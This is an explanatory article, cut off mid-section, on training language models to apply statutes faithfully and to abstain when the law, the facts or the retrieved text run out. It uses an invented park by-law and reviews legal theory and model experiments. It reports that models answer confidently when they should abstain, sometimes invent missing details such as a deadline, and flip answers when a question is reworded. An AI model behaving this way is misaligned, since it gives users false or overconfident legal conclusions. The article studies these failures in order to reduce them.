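# Training AI models to apply statutes faithfully and abstain where the law runs out

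## What does it mean to apply a statute faithfully and to stop where it runs out?

A statute is a law that a legislature enacts, and a provision is one section or clause of it. Lawyers, officials and members of the public now ask large language models questions about statutes. A model applies a statute faithfully when it reaches the result that the provision's text requires on the given facts, for the reason the text gives. Where the text doesn't settle the question, the model should abstain by stating no legal conclusion and explaining why none is available. Developers can train models to do both, but they have to know which questions the text settles.

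By-laws, the local rules that a town council makes, raise the same problems as statutes and are shorter. The following invented by-law governs a town park:

- S1. "Vehicle" means a motor car, motorcycle or lorry.
- S2. No vehicle may enter the park between 8 am and 8 pm.
- S3. A lorry delivering to the park café may enter at any time.
- S4. No lorry may enter on a market day.
- S5. Whoever breaks S2 or S4 pays a fine of 50 by the due date.

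There are no other sections, so nothing sets a due date. In this example, the council also passed all five sections together, no court has interpreted them, and the town has no rule about which section prevails when two conflict.

### Seven questions about the park

| Question | Faithful response | Name for it |
|---|---|---|
| May a motor car enter at noon? | No, S2 prohibits it | S2 applies |
| May a motor car enter at 9 pm? | S2 does not prohibit it | Non-application |
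| May a pedal bicycle enter at noon? | S2 does not prohibit it | Non-application |
| May a three-wheeled motorised cabin enter at noon? | Readers can disagree whether it is a "vehicle" | Unclear case |
| May a lorry deliver to the café on a market day? | S3 and S4 give opposite results | Conflict |
| When must a driver pay the fine? | No section sets a date | Gap |
| A car entered at an unstated hour. Did its driver break S2? | It depends on the hour | Missing fact |

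The car at noon is an easy case, but the reason matters as well as the result. A model that answers "no, because cars endanger children" is right by luck. The same reasoning would lead it to keep out a fast cyclist, whom S2 does not exclude. Applying a rule to a case that its text does not cover is called over-extension.

For the car at 9 pm and the bicycle, the by-law yields a definite answer, and "the by-law is unclear about bicycles" would be a false abstention. The word "means" in S1 does the work, because it marks the list as complete. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, give the underlying maxim: when a legislator has listed the items exhaustively, anything missing from the list falls outside the rule. They add that it can be unclear whether a list is exhaustive. Had the council written "includes" in place of "means", the bicycle would be arguable.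 (Whether the law positively permits the car at 9 pm, or S2 merely fails to prohibit it, depends on a closure rule, a legal rule about what follows from silence.)

The cabin has a motor, a roof and doors, like a car, but it has three wheels and goes no faster than a mobility scooter. It is unclear whether the cabin is any of the three listed things. A model has no reason to abstain over whether it is a motor car or a motorcycle, since S1 treats the two alike. A useful answer names the words whose meaning is in doubt and gives the case for each reading.

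On a market day the café's lorry falls under both S3, which allows it in at any time, and S4, which bans all lorries. Lawyers' standard maxims for such conflicts don't resolve this one. One maxim is that the specific rule prevails over the general one, but S3 is more specific about the purpose of the trip and S4 about the day. Another is that the later rule prevails over the earlier, but the council passed these two together. Linna and Linna would also restrict that maxim to laws of identical scope. They list a further maxim that exceptions should be read narrowly. The town's lawyer could use it to argue that S3 relaxes only the hours in S2 and leaves S4 in force. The café's lawyer would point to the words "at any time". Both arguments are reasonable, and without a rule to rank the two sections, the by-law provides no basis for choosing between them.

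*Legal Gaps* (Chiassoni, 2021) describes a systematic way to look for conflicts and gaps, taken from the legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. It uses two tax rules as an example: citizens ought to pay income tax, and farmers ought not to. The method lists every combination of the two properties, being a citizen and being a farmer, and checks what follows from the rules in each case.

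| Person | Rule for citizens | Rule for farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen and farmer | Pay | Do not pay |
| Citizen, not a farmer | Pay | – |
| Farmer, not a citizen | – | Do not pay |
| Neither | – | – |

The top row is a conflict. Chiassoni points out that whether the empty bottom row is a gap depends on which properties count as relevant. If the rules concern only people who are citizens or farmers, the bottom row is outside their scope and no rule is missing. To establish that an empty row is a gap, we also have to show that the law needs a rule there.

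The by-law works without a rule for bicycles, but S5 makes payment depend on a date that no section supplies. Chiassoni calls this second situation a technical gap, in which one rule cannot take effect because another is missing. Chiassoni reports that the jurist Hans Kelsen rejected the word "gap" even here. Kelsen held that a law making an office elective but omitting the election procedure leaves the procedure to the officials who apply it. A driver who asks when to pay gets the same reply under either description: the fine is 50, the by-law sets no date, and somebody with authority will have to set one. Answering "within 30 days" would be inventing a deadline, even if that period is common. The abstention covers only the date, because the text determines the amount.

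### The settled core and the doubtful fringe

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park without defining "vehicle". The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or aeroplanes. Hart reasoned that people can regulate behaviour with general words only if each word has some standard instance that nobody doubts, so every rule must have a "core of settled meaning". Around this core is a "penumbra of debatable cases", which grows as people invent new things. These cases share some features with the standard instance but lack others or have additional features of their own.

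Hart argued that deduction cannot settle cases in this fringe. A deduction would need the premise that the thing is a vehicle, which is the point in dispute, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word covers the case. Hart did not think such decisions were arbitrary. A judge may have sound reasons to hold that an aeroplane is not a vehicle for this rule, but the reasons are not logically conclusive, and they seem to depend on some idea of what the law ought to be.

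S1 of the invented by-law shows that drafting can settle some unclear cases but not all of them. Its definition moves Hart's bicycle from the fringe to clearly outside the rule. But the fringe then shifts from the word "vehicle" to the words "motor car" and "motorcycle", and it is unclear whether either covers the three-wheeled cabin.

Court decisions shrink the fringe too. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains how, using an account from the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because it has a motor and reaches speeds dangerous to pedestrians, and that this reason outweighs its recreational use. A later court must then classify a motorised scooter as a vehicle if the scooter poses the same danger. It must not classify a child's tricycle as one, since the only reason that applies is recreation. An ambulance raises a consideration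 that no court has yet weighed, so a court may decide either way, and its ruling will bind the next court. An example that a developer correctly labels as unclear this year may therefore have a definite answer after one judgment.

Not everyone accepts that there is a core in Hart's sense. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) summarises the view of Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, as insisting that a rule's language by itself could never determine any legal outcome. Suppose the council has a crane set an old lorry on a plinth in the park at noon, as a memorial. S1 lists lorries, yet few readers would fine the council. If Fuller was right, even the easy answer about the car at noon rests partly on a shared sense of what park rules are for. Training a model does not require settling this debate, because it needs cases on which competent readers agree, whatever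 the source of their agreement. The ordinary car is still such a case, despite the memorial lorry. Heydari and Leowald suggest that such cases are common in deadline calculations, tax computations, eligibility rules and statutory cross-references. They assume, rather than measure, how large a share of law these areas make up.

### Four reasons for not answering

"I cannot give you an answer" can be the right reply for four quite different reasons. Only one of them concerns the law itself.

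The law may be silent or unclear, as with the cabin, the market-day delivery and the due date, so that no further fact or reading will produce the answer. The model should then report what it found, name the sections or words responsible, and leave the decision to somebody with the power to make it. Philosophers disagree about which cases the law leaves undecided. Joseph Raz accepted that imprecise concepts and conflicting reasons leave the law indeterminate but denied that silence does. Navarro (2024) rejects that denial in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, arguing that calling an action "permitted" because no rule forbids it does not turn an unregulated case into a regulated one.

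The facts may be incomplete. The by-law fully covers the car at an unstated hour, and only the time is missing. The model can ask for the time, or answer that the driver broke S2 if it was between 8 am and 8 pm and otherwise did not. A court that cannot discover the hour can use the burden of proof, which decides who loses when a fact stays unproven. Linna and Linna stress that judges must apply this rule and may not leave the case open. A model that drafts a judgment would need the rule too, while a model that advises the driver can ask what time it was.

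Legal theorists have long distinguished doubt about facts from doubt about whether a word applies, often calling them "gaps of knowledge" and "gaps of recognition". Both terms use "gap" more broadly than we did for the missing due date. Jurists handle missing facts with legal presumptions and vague concepts by redefining them. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) argues that Alchourrón and Bulygin have no relevant reason to stress the distinction if vagueness is only a kind of ignorance, as they treat it. This may well be right about their theory, but it matters less when designing a model's replies, because a witness may remember what time the car came in but cannot report whether the cabin is a motor car.

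The relevant text may not have reached the model. Many legal tools built on language models use retrieval, in which a search program picks passages from a collection and places them in the model's prompt. Suppose a user asks about a café delivery at noon on an ordinary day, and the search returns only S1, S2 and S5. Those three sections imply that the lorry may not enter, but S3, which the search missed, lets it in. The model should ask for the rest of the by-law or search again. Until it has the full text, it has no basis for saying what the by-law leaves open.

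Most of the experimental work on legal abstention concerns this third situation. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) started from 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, each with a passage that supports the answer. To make a question unanswerable, the researchers replaced that passage, and every other passage from the same numbered part of the source book, with ten unrelated or merely similar ones. The preferred response was then to abstain, even though the law did have an answer that the prompt no longer contained. A model could do well on this test by learning to abstain whenever no passage addresses the question. That habit would fail on the question about the due date, which S5 addresses directly but does not answer.

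Finally, the model may be unable to work out the answer. A user may ask about the park by-law without supplying its text, and the by-law may have appeared rarely or never in the training data. Or the user may supply the text, but the reasoning may be too hard for the model. The remedy is to consult the source or a more reliable adviser. It is hard to train a model to abstain for this reason because its expressed confidence must match its accuracy, and Linna and Linna describe language models as poor at such self-assessment and often overconfident.

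Confusing these reasons misleads users. If the search missed S3 and the user reads "the law does not settle this", they will believe something false about the law and may turn back a lorry that was allowed to enter. A user asked to "please supply more context" when S5 has a real gap will look for a section that does not exist.

### Who wants this behaviour

Lawyers and courts value abstention because it makes answers more reliable. Franzone and colleagues observe that unsupported legal conclusions can look highly convincing, so a refusal is often the better output. Linna and Linna add that an obligation without a clear rule behind it can damage legal certainty and people's legitimate expectations. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as they should, have other reasons to be interested in law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo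 and colleagues (2026) argue that law, at least in democracies, comes from public and accountable institutions, whereas companies write most of the specifications that now govern AI behaviour. They also see legal interpretation as a source of tested methods for handling ambiguous instructions, which are common in those specifications ("uphold fairness" is one of their examples). Their wider proposal is that AI systems should themselves obey the law, which is a separate matter from answering questions about it. The case for abstention is strongest for an adviser that has no authority to decide. A judge, as Linna and Linna point out, must deliver a judgment even when the law has a gap, by analogy, from general principles, or in some cases by dismissing the claim.

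### How developers train it

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine how probable each possible next word is. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's parameters using chosen examples or preferences.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. One example might contain the five sections, the question about the due date, and the answer "The driver owes 50, but no section sets a date for payment." The model learns by imitating such answers and gets no direct signal about what to avoid. Linna and Linna mention that the method needs high-quality data and can degrade abilities that the new examples do not exercise.

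Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For the due date, the worse response might be "The driver must pay within 30 days." Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores a response to a prompt, giving higher scores to better responses. The usual test of a reward model is the share of pairs not used in training in which it scores the better response higher, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

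Some reward models have a dedicated output for the score. Franzone and colleagues also compute scores from an ordinary language model, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that it assigns to the successive pieces (tokens) of a response *r* of length *T*:

score(*r*) = log p(*r*₁) + log p(*r*₂) + … + log p(*r*_T)

where each probability takes into account the prompt and all earlier tokens. The logarithms are never positive, so long responses tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of one half, a response of 5 tokens scores about −3.5 and a response of 20 tokens about −13.9. A curt "I cannot answer" could beat a careful account of a gap on length alone. Dividing the sum by *T* gives both responses the same score, about −0.7, and Franzone and colleagues do this on their legal test.

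Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, so that the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Franzone and colleagues tried both DPO and supervised fine-tuning on their preference pairs and found DPO consistently more effective for training a model to judge legal answers. Their comparison does not show which method is better for training a model to write them.

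In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. The reward can come from a reward model. It is called a verifiable reward if it instead comes from a program or a check against a known result, without a learned judge. Heydari and Leowald propose a legal version in which a language model translates a statute into a formal language that a computer can execute (autoformalisation), a separate program accepts or rejects the translation, and the verdict is the reward.

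A check of this general kind is simple to build for the car at noon, because a program can compare the model's answer with the expected one, "prohibited". The program can reward "unclear" for the three-wheeled cabin only if somebody has already decided that the case is unclear, and competent readers may disagree about that too.

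## How do models behave at the edge of a rule without special training?

A developer who wants a model to follow a statute's wording needs to know how far existing models stray from it. The most informative cases are those where a rule's text and purpose lead to different results. In the park example, S2 covers the memorial lorry, which endangers nobody, but not a fast cyclist, who may endanger people.

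### When text and purpose disagree

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) gave people and models four short rules, each with a stated purpose, and asked whether somebody had broken them. In one example, a restaurant owner had posted the rule "No Dogs Permitted" to stop unruly pets from causing a disturbance. Each rule came with four kinds of case.

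| Who enters the restaurant | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A man with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind man with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A man with a naughty pet monkey | No | Yes |
| Colleagues meeting over dinner | No | No |

The other rules banned vehicles from a park, shoes from an apartment and the shooting of wild animals. The researchers recruited 120 people, 115 of whom gave usable answers. They also ran four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) 240 times each. Each participant, and each model on each run, rated 16 cases on a seven-point scale for how strongly they agreed that the person in the story "broke the rule". Some rated cases that were already online. Others rated matching cases that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers to these.

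Text and purpose both affected every model's ratings. In the new cases, breaking the text raised models' ratings by 2.62 to 3.54 points, and defeating the purpose raised them by 2.43 to 3.19. Breaking the text raised people's ratings by a similar amount, 2.78 points. With the older, published cases, both people and models gave the text more weight, which the researchers had not predicted. Because people shifted too, the cause is more likely a difference between the two sets of cases than the models' familiarity with the published ones. Nobody had noticed that difference when writing the cases, so a developer writing training examples could also unintentionally change how literally a model reads a rule.

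In another experiment the same four models answered yes or no, which makes departures from the wording easier to count. If the text alone decided, a model would find a breach in every case in the first column below and in none in the second. Nunes and colleagues report these rates for two of the models:

| Model | Finds a breach when only the text is broken | Finds a breach when only the purpose is defeated |
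|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 89–98% | 18–24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54–70% | 46–49% |

Claude mostly followed the text but applied rules too broadly in about a fifth of the cases outside it. Gemini found a breach in nearly half of those cases, and it often excused people who had plainly broken the text. Half the prompts told the model it had four seconds to answer and the other half told it to reflect for fifteen, which accounts for the ranges. Neither instruction changed the amount of computation, since the model produced a single token either way. Even so, Gemini enforced the text in 70% of text-only cases when told to reflect and in 54% when told to hurry. The instruction had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or Llama.

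Newer models also weigh both a rule's text and its purpose. In four smaller models, among them GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the text counted for roughly twice as much as the purpose, but the purpose still mattered under every system prompt and with the rating scale reversed. The researchers also varied how much reasoning five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did before answering. Most applied the rules in much the same way at every setting. With Sonnet 5, more reasoning slightly weakened the effect of the text, from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort. More reasoning alone is therefore unlikely to make a model keep to the wording.

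These experiments measure what models do by default. The short system prompts stated that the model was taking part in a study, and the longer ones added instructions about the answer's format. None included an instruction to apply only the rule's wording. A model given that instruction might well perform better.

People can also disagree about whether sensitivity to purpose is a fault. Nunes and colleagues count it as a sign that models have mastered the concept of a rule, and anyone who shares Fuller's view of the park would agree. But an answer that adds the council's aims without saying so can mislead a user who asks what S2 prohibits. A faithful model could still mention those aims by saying that the rule does not cover the monkey, although admitting the monkey defeats the rule's purpose.

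### When somebody rewords the question

Judges in the United States often ask how ordinary speakers of English would understand a legal term. Kevin Newsom, a federal judge, has put such questions to language models. One of his cases depended on whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline was doing "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Newsom reasoned that models are trained on so much everyday English that they can predict how people ordinarily use a word.

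Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. The task resembles applying a statute, since the model reads a definition and decides whether it covers the facts. The researchers gave 15 models each scenario with the question worded nine ways, keeping the facts and the contract the same. For example, they asked whether John is covered, "yes or no", then reversed the order to "no or yes", asked whether he is *not* covered, and asked whether the model disagrees that he is covered.

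Of the 2,070 pairings of 15 models with 138 scenarios, only 9 produced the same conclusion under all nine wordings. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so the facts can't have affected their conclusions.

The figure of 9 in 2,070 understates the consistency of the best model, GPT-4, which reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Some of the wordings are also hard for people, particularly "do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered?" Three wordings that used disagreement or negation, and one that offered lettered options, produced 67% of the answers that went against a model's own majority. But even without those four wordings, the models were fully consistent in only 33% of cases.

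The researchers compared the models' answers with about 30 human judgments per scenario. GPT-4 came closest when asked a plain yes-or-no question. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered. With the best cut-off chosen in hindsight, they predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered".

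One of GPT-4's errors looks like over-extension. A sculptor's policy covered damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". She filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. Paint isn't water, although the leak was much like the accidents the clause was written for.

This instability is compatible with the steady effects of text and purpose that Nunes and colleagues found across prompts, because an average over many cases can hold steady while individual answers flip. Nunes and colleagues also used newer models and never negated the question. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, so their results are weak evidence about current reasoning models. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider have since tested such models on a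 legal interpretation task. In the title of their 2026 paper, they describe the models as "more robust" but able to "diverge from human consensus".

A model that takes its answer from the text should give the same answer however the user phrases the question. Purushothama and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, a party to a dispute can keep rewording the question until the model gives the answer they want. Developers can easily check for this by asking each test question in several forms, including negative ones, and giving credit only when the conclusions match.

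### One confident reading

A model might consistently call the three-wheeled cabin a vehicle under all nine wordings, but the user would never learn that competent readers disagree. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the debate through which people would normally decide. The concept covers both ambiguity proper, in which a word has several distinct meanings, and vagueness, in which one meaning has an uncertain boundary. They consider "landscaping" ambiguous because it can mean changing how land looks or maintaining what grows there. The doubt about the cabin is mostly due to vagueness.

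Newsom's use of a language model assumed that "landscaping" has one correct ordinary meaning and that the model can provide it. Purushothama and colleagues dispute that the model can provide the meaning, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute that there is a single correct one, an objection that would hold even if models became perfectly reliable. A judge faced with competing definitions would normally compare them, weigh the consequences and publish reasons that a higher court can review. The model's output was only that installing a trampoline could be landscaping, or under other prompts that it could not, followed by a tidy explanation.

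When this happens, the user doesn't see the other reasonable readings or learn that the case was borderline. Knowing which cases are borderline also matters to whoever writes the rules. If a model sorts every odd machine into "vehicle" or "not a vehicle" without flagging the borderline ones, the council never finds out that S1 needs amending.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people collapse ambiguity too, and that a model often has to choose a reading to be useful. But they argue that models differ from people because one system gives its readings to enormous numbers of users, users tend to take a polished answer as final, and there is no procedure for appealing it. They support these claims with examples and earlier research but make no new measurements, so they establish that collapse can do harm but don't show how often it happens in legal questions.

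The experiment on dogs and guide dogs provides a little evidence about frequency. Nunes and colleagues adjusted each model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to match the variation among people as closely as possible. People's ratings of the same case still had an average standard deviation of 1.16, compared with 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o. (The differences for the other two models were not statistically significant.) A developer who repeatedly gets the same answer to a question from one of these models can't conclude that human readers would agree with one another.

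Gur-Arieh and colleagues blame training that rewards confident answers and penalises hedging. One remedy they discuss, for moderating online content, is to have the model judge a case against several paraphrases of the same policy and to send the case to a person if the verdicts differ. This would work for statutes only if the model gave consistent verdicts on clear cases. Most of the models Purushothama and colleagues tested changed their conclusions so readily that a similar check using reworded questions would have flagged almost every scenario, clear or not.

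### When a fact or a provision is missing

None of the experiments so far gave models a way to abstain. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether models do so when they should. They assembled 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones and sorted them into six groups:

- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions with a false premise
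- questions whose answers have changed since the model's training
- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions whose context lacks a necessary detail
- questions whose intent is unclear

For example, a user might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. None of the 20 datasets is about law.

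The researchers counted any response that avoided a definitive answer as abstention, including a partial answer that pointed out what was missing. Under that definition, "the fine is 50, but no section sets a date" would count. A small language model classified the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Models were usually right when they abstained, so the main problem was answering when they should have abstained. Larger models in the Llama family were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

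The best-known finding is that models abstain less after reasoning fine-tuning, which trains them to work through a problem at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics, where s1.1 had become more accurate. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out, and sometimes the model made up the missing detail and carried on.

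The researchers also followed one model, Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO generally improved abstention, but not on questions that lacked a necessary detail. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then made abstention worse. The researchers suggest that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to answer even questions that have no answer. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the reward. If they are right, rewarding a model only for correct answers about when cars may enter the park could make it more likely to invent a due date for the fine.

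The 24% figure comes from two pairs of models, all released by early 2025. It is good evidence that reasoning training can make models worse at abstaining, but it doesn't reliably indicate how large the effect is in 2026 models. The damage is partly reversible, since a system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more false abstentions.

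Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, apply these results to people who go to court without a lawyer, who often leave out important facts because they don't know which ones matter. Legal benchmarks mostly contain questions that an expert has already tidied up, so a model's scores can improve every year while it still guesses at facts a layperson left out. Lou and Shin fear that reasoning training will widen this gap between benchmark scores and performance with laypeople. They are extrapolating from maths problems and general knowledge to legal advice, and AbstentionBench can't confirm that the results carry over.

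In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on legislation using South Korean fire-safety law, where acts often leave details to decrees, which in turn leave them to technical standards. For instance, one provision limits openings on a windowless floor to 1/30 of the floor area but relies on a different decree to define "floor area". The researchers had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions meant to require both provisions in such a pair. They removed 1,076 questions that could be answered from the first provision alone and 58 that could not be answered even with both, leaving 3,395.

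Five models answered the questions with neither provision, with both, and with only the first. When they had only the first, the correct choice was the option saying that the question could not be answered from the information given.

| Model | No provisions: correct | Both provisions: correct | First provision only: correctly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.60% | 85.24% | 72.10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.54% | 86.06% | 54.38% |
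| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.38% | 81.72% | 52.31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.32% | 79.46% | 51.34% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 65.13% | 84.47% | 42.97% |

Qwen3-32B was the most accurate model when it had both provisions, but when one was missing it correctly abstained only 54.38% of the time, compared with 72.10% for GPT-4o. The prompt listed abstention as an option and told the models to choose it when the evidence was insufficient, so these rates may be higher than a user would see in an ordinary conversation. GPT-4o missed 14.76% of the questions with both provisions, but this figure is harder to interpret because it combines wrong answers with any false abstentions.

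Chae and colleagues describe the failures to abstain as hallucination, meaning that the model made something up, but some of them may be correct answers from memory. GPT-4o got two thirds of the questions right without being given any provisions, so evidently it had learned some of this law in training or could guess the answers. A model that uses the correct definition of "floor area" from memory hasn't followed the instruction to rely on the documents, but it hasn't misstated the law.

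The same doubt applies to the most striking result from Chae and colleagues. When they trained the two Qwen models further on legal texts, accuracy rose both when the models were given neither provision and when they were given the two together, but correct abstention fell. Chae and colleagues conclude that legal training made the models overconfident. The training may also have taught the models the provisions that the test withheld. Comparing the option each model chose with the one the missing provision supports would help separate these explanations.

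### Which reasons for not answering the experiments covered

Most of this evidence concerns missing facts and missing text, two of the four reasons set out earlier. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss unclear law but ran no experiment. The insurance scenarios probably include unclear cases, but the models had to choose a side, while the human participants could answer "can't decide". Models did relatively well on the AbstentionBench questions that nobody can answer, but a famous unsolved problem is easier to recognise than a statute that refers to a date without setting one.

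| Experiment | Reason for not answering | Could the model abstain? |
|---|---|---|
| Nunes and colleagues | None, since the text settled the cases | No |
| Purushothama and colleagues | Unclear wording, in some scenarios | No |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Missing facts or text, and limits of the model's knowledge; also unknown answers outside law | Yes, in its own words |
| Chae and colleagues | Missing text | Yes, by choosing a listed option |

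## Can the edge of a law be specified well enough to train on?

In most of the abstention experiments above, researchers made questions unanswerable by leaving out a fact or a provision, so they knew the correct label in advance. An unclear word or a gap in the law is harder to label because someone has to read the provision and decide where it stops applying. That person has to know what follows legally when a statute is silent, which differs between branches of law and between countries. Other competent readers may disagree about where the provision stops, and a court may later change the answer.

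### The same silence under different laws

Criminal law has the strictest closure rule. As Linna and Linna put it, an act can be an offence only if the law defined it as one at the time. Many legal systems add a ban on analogy, so a court may not convict people merely because their conduct resembles an offence. Article 22 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains this ban and requires judges to read an ambiguous definition of a crime in favour of the accused.

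Civil courts have a different duty. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, judges who refuse to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient risk prosecution for denial of justice. Article 4 doesn't tell them what to decide. (A criminal judge can comply with it by acquitting, so it is compatible with the ban on analogy.)

Article 1 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Swiss Civil Code* (1907) directs the court to customary law when neither the wording of the law nor its interpretation supplies a provision. If there is no custom either, the court decides by the rule it would make if it were the legislator, following established doctrine and case law.

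The missing due date in S5 shows how these rules change the label. Suppose another law makes it an offence to pay a town's fine late, and a driver still hasn't paid after 60 days. A criminal court can't borrow a 30-day limit from the town's parking rules, so the driver has not committed the offence. Suppose instead that the 50 is an ordinary civil debt and the town sues for interest from the day payment fell due. A judge then has to decide which day that was, even though S5 doesn't say.

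| Question about the missing date | Rule for silence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the driver guilty of paying late? | Ban on analogy | No |
| May a French judge refuse to rule on the interest because S5 sets no date? | Article 4 | No |
| From what date will a Swiss court award interest? | Article 1 | Abstain on the date, and explain how the court will choose one |
| When must the driver pay? | None supplied | Abstain on the date; the fine is 50 |

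The text of S5 is the same in every row, but only two of the four questions have definite answers. The label also depends on the model's task, since a model drafting the Swiss judgment has to propose a date.

The ban on analogy helps less with unclear words. A court that fines the driver of the three-wheeled cabin is interpreting S1 if the cabin falls within the ordinary meaning of "motor car", and extending S1 by analogy if the cabin only resembles one. Lawyers who disagree about whether the cabin is a motor car will also disagree about which of these the court is doing. A rule that resolves doubt in favour of the accused could produce a definite "no offence", but Linna and Linna warn that maxims of interpretation vary in strength between legal systems. An annotator therefore needs to know how much doubt the local courts require before they apply the rule.

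### When competent readers disagree

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often readers disagree about rules written for AI systems, rather than about statutes. The rules came from the AI company Anthropic's "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge responses during training. The researchers reworded 56 of these principles as commands, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment."

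They then took a random sample of 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and ChatGPT. Five openly available models served as judges: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. Each read a rule and a conversation and answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's response complied. The judges applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations and the five most disputed rules to all 5,000.

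For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Judges disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, about a rule that required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. Even for a rule about freedom of thought and religion, which was among the least disputed, they disagreed in 21% of conversations.

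Some of these disputes are probably about whether the rule applies at all. Suppose a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and gets it. One judge may find that the response breaks the equality rule because it never mentions equality, while another may find that it complies because nothing in it offends against equality. The judges could only answer "yes" or "no", so they couldn't report that the rule was irrelevant. He et al. note that training with an AI constitution includes no explicit check of whether a rule applies, but they didn't measure how much disagreement this causes. Annotators of statutes need a separate "does not apply" option for the same reason.

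To compare rules, He and colleagues calculated entropy, which measures how evenly a panel splits. If *p* is the share of judges who answer yes, then

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A panel of five has an entropy of 0 when it is unanimous, about 0.72 when it splits 4–1 and about 0.97 when it splits 3–2. Entropy for the equality rule averaged 0.81.

How contested a rule looks depends heavily on the panel that judges it. The researchers also had a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge the rules under 12 methods of interpretation, such as giving every word its ordinary meaning or serving the rule's purpose. Most of the methods were adapted from the canons that American judges use to read statutes. The equality rule was now the most stable of all 56, with an entropy of at most 0.03. The rules on torture and on freedom of thought, which had caused relatively little disagreement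 among the five models, were now among the five most disputed.

He and colleagues also tested which way models lean when given no method. They selected the conversations in which a model reached opposite verdicts under a "narrow" method, which applies the words exactly as written, and a "broad" one, which serves the rule's purpose even if that means departing from the text. They then checked which verdict the model had given without instructions. Averaged over the 56 rules, all five models leaned broad, although most leaned narrow on a few rules. The methods that matched the models' default verdicts least often included the canon that a matter the text doesn't cover is to be treated as not covered. That canon is almost exactly what a developer who wants faithful application is trying to teach. Nunes and colleagues found that the text usually counted for more than the purpose, but their rules,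 such as "No Dogs Permitted", had much more definite wording.

It isn't clear what the disagreement measures. He and colleagues treat entropy as an estimate of how ambiguous the rule is. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a blog post by Nadeem, He and colleagues about the same work, describes the method as modelling epistemic uncertainty, which better knowledge would reduce. A developer would train the model to abstain if the rule is ambiguous, but would find better annotators if the readers are ignorant. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the judges gave no reasons and no lawyers judged the same conversations. Some of the dissent may also be noise, since the insurance experiment showed that models change their answers when somebody merely rewords a question.

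### Fixing the method of interpretation

One remedy is to leave the rule unchanged and tell every reader how to interpret it. He et al. added each of the 12 interpretive methods in turn to all five judges' prompts and measured the average entropy on the five most disputed rules.

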